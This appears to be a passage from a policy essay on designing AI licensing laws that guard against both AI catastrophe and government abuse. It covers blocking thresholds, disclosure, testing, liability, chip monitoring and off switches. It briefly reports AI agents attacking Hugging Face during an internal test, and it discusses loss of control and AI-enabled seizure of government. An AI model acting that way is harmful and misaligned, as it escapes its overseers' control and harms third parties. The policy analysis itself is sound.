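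A stop order can be less intrusive than refusing a license, even though it sounds like the harshest of the three. It applies to a run that officials can examine, and the developer loses five days if a five-day stop turns out to be a mistake. The danger grows if the agency can renew the order indefinitely or keeps using it against the same company. Legislators should therefore judge how reversible the power is by imagining a long series of orders from a hostile government, not just one mistaken order.

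Anthropic has proposed a strict standard for a related power, the government's power to block AI models. Under its confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, the government could block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*).

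Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) complained that the proposal would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. Neely answers that a threshold for this one power doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. That is right, because other laws can deal with those harms. Neely is more worried that a company that would be subject to the test wrote its first draft, and expects the definition of "imminent" and the burden of proof to matter more than the numbers.

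Requiring a judge protects people who fear the state, but requiring that the danger be "imminent" could defeat the purpose of precaution. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction in five years is far more dangerous than one about to cause $1 billion in damage, but a judge might be able to block only the second. Another limitation is that the draft applies to a model's release, so it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

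## Measures that could lower both risks

A legislature that cannot decide which catastrophe is worse can still look for measures that make both less likely. Graham and Wiener called these risk-superior moves. Compulsory disclosure might make both less likely on its own, whereas judicial review only makes a licensing law less dangerous.

| Measure | How it could lower AI risk | How someone might abuse it | Evidence so far |
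|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and whistleblower protection | Outsiders learn of dangers sooner | Officials use the reports to choose companies to pressure | Several US states have such laws, but their effect on catastrophic risk is unknown |
| Independent testing | Testers find what a developer missed or hid | Officials or developers pick friendly testers | METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic was informative, but qualified testers are scarce |
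| Strict liability after harm | Developers have a financial reason to be careful | A prosecutor sues only disfavored companies | Courts apply it to other dangerous activities |
| Bans on destructive uses, with limits on government use | Fewer people misuse AI | Police monitor users to enforce the bans | Bans on weapons are familiar, but governments have evaded limits on surveillance |
| Safeguards in a licensing law | Little direct effect | Developers use the courts to delay a stop order | Anthropic won one of its two cases |
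| Scheduled reviews | Rules keep up with new dangers | The agency uses reviews to widen its powers | Common in health and environmental regulation |
| Privacy-preserving checks on chips | Inspectors detect forbidden training | Whoever approves computing work shuts out rivals | Mostly research proposals |

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Disclosure has the widest political support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI, including state bills, a European code and voluntary commitments by companies. Under all nine, developers write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. Most also protect whistleblowers.

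Reporting duties for AI developers lower AI risk if someone outside the company notices a danger in time to act. They could also make it harder for a company to take power with a model that nobody else knows about. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that developers' risk reports cover unusually risky models used only internally, which such a company would probably rely on.

Whistleblowers can expose officials as well as companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes protections for people working on AI inside a government. Staff could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, and the law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out made a catastrophe less likely. A legislature could give the staff of an AI agency the same protections and extend them to reports that a minister had told staff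 to deny a rival a license.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) finds disclosure the easiest part of OpenAI's proposed federal law to put into practice. But the developer would write the report and decide what to leave out, for reasons "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator. That would help against a secretive company, but it would also give officials information that voters don't have.

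A different problem with the duty to report incidents is deciding what counts as one. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Developers may also never hear about incidents caused by models they have released for anyone to download.

### Independent testing

An outside evaluator can examine a company's secret evidence without handing it to the government. Anthropic's framework would require each large developer to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, question the company and publish a review, including an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. Because companies might choose a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the highest-rated ones at random.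 Random assignment would also make it harder for officials to send a hostile evaluator to a company they disliked, though they could still manipulate the ratings.

Legislators have been hesitant to require outside evaluation. CSIS found that California and New York both removed the requirement from their bills before passing them, while Illinois kept it. The federal government has since moved closer to Illinois's approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

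There may not be enough auditors to hire. Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the testing itself, which might be faster and less open to company influence. But officials would then control both the evidence and the decision, which would worry people who fear the state. A legislature could require both a government test and an independent one, and have both testers publish their conclusions so that outsiders could see any disagreement.

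Both risks also depend on what happens when an evaluation misses its deadline. Under OpenAI's proposal, a government center would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but couldn't block them, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. Khan objects that this rule would be weakest when the center was busiest. If a missed deadline instead prevented release, a government could block a model by understaffing the center. Khan proposes an extension with a fixed limit, which is better than either rule for someone who takes both dangers seriously.

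### Strict liability

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) argues that one failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb, and that the law already imposes strict liability for other ultrahazardous activities.

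Tsalidis's bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures or sickens at least 500, does more than $1 billion of damage to property, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer that released a model for download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified it. The bill exempts ordinary users, cloud providers and companies that only build products on the model.

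Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring officials to know in advance which precautions are needed. It also gives a government little power to abuse, because nobody needs permission to train a model. A state attorney general could still choose which companies to sue, but would have to persuade a court.

The incentive becomes too weak as the disaster gets larger, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion would expect to lose only $500 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion to remove the danger, although the spending would be well worth it for everyone else.

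Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, add that courts need a defendant they can identify and reach, which rules out many foreign governments and anonymous criminals. Liability also does little against tyranny by a company. The model bill covers deaths, injuries, damage and disruption, so a company that used AI to take control of a government without causing any of these would probably owe nothing under it.

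### Bans on uses and limits on the state

Dwarkesh Patel would regulate AI roughly as governments regulated the Industrial Revolution. Factories made chemical weapons possible, but free societies restricted the weapons without giving the state control of every factory. Patel would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would be unacceptable if a person did them. He would also have separate laws against government abuses such as an AI-powered surveillance state.

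These bans leave less room for political interpretation, because a court can judge whether an attack took place much more easily than whether a model might someday be catastrophic. But they are weaker as a precaution. Breaking into other people's computers was already a crime when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A ban deters people who might choose to break it, but when developers lose control of a system, possibly nobody chose the result. Enforcement can also conflict with the other half of Patel's proposal. Curl and Rozenshtein note that rules about particular uses are more precise than rules about chips, but somebody has to monitor those uses, which may require centralized power.

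The limits on government deserve support whatever happens to the bans. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, makes several specific proposals:

- Governments could not use fully autonomous weapons against people at home.
- Autonomous weapons used elsewhere would have to respond to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, perhaps through an "off switch" held by judges or a legal review panel.
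- Agencies could no longer get around privacy protections by buying Americans' data from private companies and analyzing it in bulk.
- Anyone facing a regulatory or legal action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government was using in that action.

The off switch might reduce both dangers, because someone outside the chain of command could use it to stop a malfunctioning weapon or one obeying an illegal order. It would work only if the ruler's engineers couldn't remove it. The rule on buying data would be easier to enforce, since purchases leave records, but it wouldn't cover information the government collects itself.

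Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block models. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only for those dangers, and the law would have to protect against political favoritism. The Commerce Department followed no such procedure when it made Anthropic withdraw its models two days later.

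Amodei runs a company that these rules would affect. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Rich companies can more easily afford compulsory testing, and a right to powerful AI advice would bring customers to companies that sell it. But a government could use the blocking power against Anthropic, and limits on autonomous weapons would reduce what a supplier could sell to the military. Amodei accepts that AI companies need checks, and says AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to companies or governments. His main example of a check on companies is Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is much weaker evidence than an outside body with legal powers would be.

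### Safeguards written into a licensing law

A legislature that wants an agency to have the power to stop AI can limit how the agency uses that power. Anthropic's framework suggests that the agency act only on a short list of violations, such as a missing evaluation or an outside assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own opinion of the risk would not be enough. The agency would also have to ask a court for the remedy and treat models with equivalent capabilities alike.

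One measure is to divide authority among an evaluator, an agency and a judge. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of going along with a politically motivated order. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three go along is less than 1 percent. If one president has appointed or intimidated all of them, the chance could be close to 20 percent. Separate appointments and budgets therefore matter more than the number of bodies.

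Dividing authority can weaken protection against dangerous models. If three bodies must all agree to stop such a model, and each would independently make the right decision nine times out of ten, they would stop it only 73 percent of the time. In Wiener's terms, requiring more approvals may just be a move along the frontier, giving up protection against AI for protection against the state. One of Anthropic's options does better by letting the agency act at once in an emergency, with its order ending after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would give the public quick protection and the company a quick hearing, provided the agency could not just reissue the order.

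Narrow definitions of catastrophe give a judge something to check. CSIS found that current American bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also counts violations of rights and harm to the environment. The American wording leaves officials less discretion, but an agency acting in advance still has some because it has to predict deaths, and a forecast of 100 deaths can be as much a matter of opinion as whether a harm is "catastrophic".

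An expiry date may make repeal more likely, but it could also remove the agency's powers at a dangerous moment if a divided Congress fails to vote on renewing them. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting only the severe powers expire and making the reporting duties permanent. Time limits can also be very long. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft that would override some state AI laws for three years but extend a 2015 cybersecurity law through fiscal 2035.

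These details have become urgent since June 2026, when CSIS reported that the strictest state bills had failed and that newer ones no longer included a compulsory shutdown. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. All three would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which had forced Anthropic's withdrawal in June.

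### Reviews that look for side effects

Wiener's planned adaptive regulation goes further than an expiry date because the law sets in advance what officials will monitor and when they will revise the rules. Wiener argues that people fight harder over a rule when they see it as their only chance to deal with a problem, and that a fixed rule becomes outdated as the world changes. When officials review the rules, they should count unintended harms along with costs and intended benefits, and a serious side effect can be a reason to change the policy.

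For the example law, reviewers would therefore need records of AI incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities that licensing had caught or missed. They would also need records of license refusals and delays, contacts between politicians and the agency, and cases the agency lost in court. If the government's critics waited three times as long for a license as its supporters did, reviewers could find out long before anyone had established a dictatorship. The reviewers should not work for the agency, because it would then be judging itself.

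Khan warns that an "adaptive" institution is also a discretionary one, and that the best-informed company will have the most influence over its revisions. Public consultation and written reasons for each change would help, though they take time. Amodei warns, conversely, that a law written too early can lock in the wrong requirements. Anthropic had this problem even with its own voluntary rules, which are much easier to change than a statute.

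Reviews help only while a country can still act on their findings, so they are no use after human extinction or once the courts can no longer constrain a ruler.

### Control of computing hardware

None of these measures would reliably stop a developer that hides its work or a country that refuses to cooperate, but controlling chips might. Curl and Rozenshtein describe chip control as a blunt tool that reaches people courts cannot. It also carries the greatest danger of abuse, because chips, unlike uranium, have many ordinary uses.

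The dispute is partly about whether inspectors could check chips without spying on their users. The "Draconian measures" essay, by thedavidsj, finds no way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the others private, and says the history of computing contains no meaningful precedent for such a method.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more hopeful. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to build an "off switch" for frontier AI. They want governments to monitor chips in ways that reveal as little as possible, and they list several techniques to investigate. Inspectors might measure a data center's electricity use. They might also restrict the connections between chips, because training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange data quickly. Future chips might carry tamper-resistant hardware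 that enforces agreed rules, or run only work approved with a digital signature.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A check on electricity use or connections could show that someone was training a very large model, but not what the model was for. That might be enough to enforce a ban on all training above a certain size, or to find unlicensed runs under the example law. It would not distinguish a dangerous model from a medical one of the same size, which is the harder task that thedavidsj gave up on. So privacy is easier to protect under a rule based only on size, but such a rule also stops harmless work.

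Even a crude rule may not protect privacy for long. As training methods improve, inspectors may have to check smaller computers, and Barnett and Scher warn that governments may also have to monitor how people modify and run finished models. The techniques are also unfinished. Barnett and Scher present them as research questions, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dedicated government project to develop them.

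Better privacy would not solve the problem of control. If chips run only approved work, whoever gives the approval can shut down a newspaper or a rival party without reading any of its files. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that central control of computing "poses a major risk of authoritarian control", and they list how to avoid it among the questions that need answers for a long moratorium. One of their suggestions is to require several parties to act together, which has the same difficulty as divided authority at home. Any country could protect a dangerous project if switching chips off required every country's agreement, or demand concessions from the others if switching them back on did.

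Barnett and Scher rate an internationally agreed halt "low" for loss of control and "mid" for harmful lock-in, which includes a stable global dictatorship. They rate light regulation "high" and "mid" respectively. By these ratings, a halt would greatly reduce the risk of losing control without increasing the risk of lock-in. But the ratings are their own judgments on a three-level scale, and two policies rated "mid" could differ greatly in risk. Barnett and Scher also assume a treaty with the same duties for every country, and they agree that a halt imposed by one powerful country on the rest would be much more dangerous.

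### If only severe powers would work

The milder measures may not be enough. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes and need more aggressive regulation than he proposes now. Barnett and Scher think light regulation is already extremely unsafe.

Milder measures can weaken the case for severe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent. Disclosure, testing and liability would lower it to 4 percent without adding to the risk of tyranny. Worldwide control of chips would lower it to 1 percent but add 2 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Compared with doing nothing, chip control removes 4 points of AI risk, so it is worth adopting unless tyranny is more than two times as bad as the AI catastrophe. Compared with the milder measures, it removes only 3 points, so it is worth adopting unless tyranny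 is more than one and a half times as bad. If the milder measures would achieve nothing, the threshold stays at two times, and the legislature has to decide how much worse one catastrophe is than the other.
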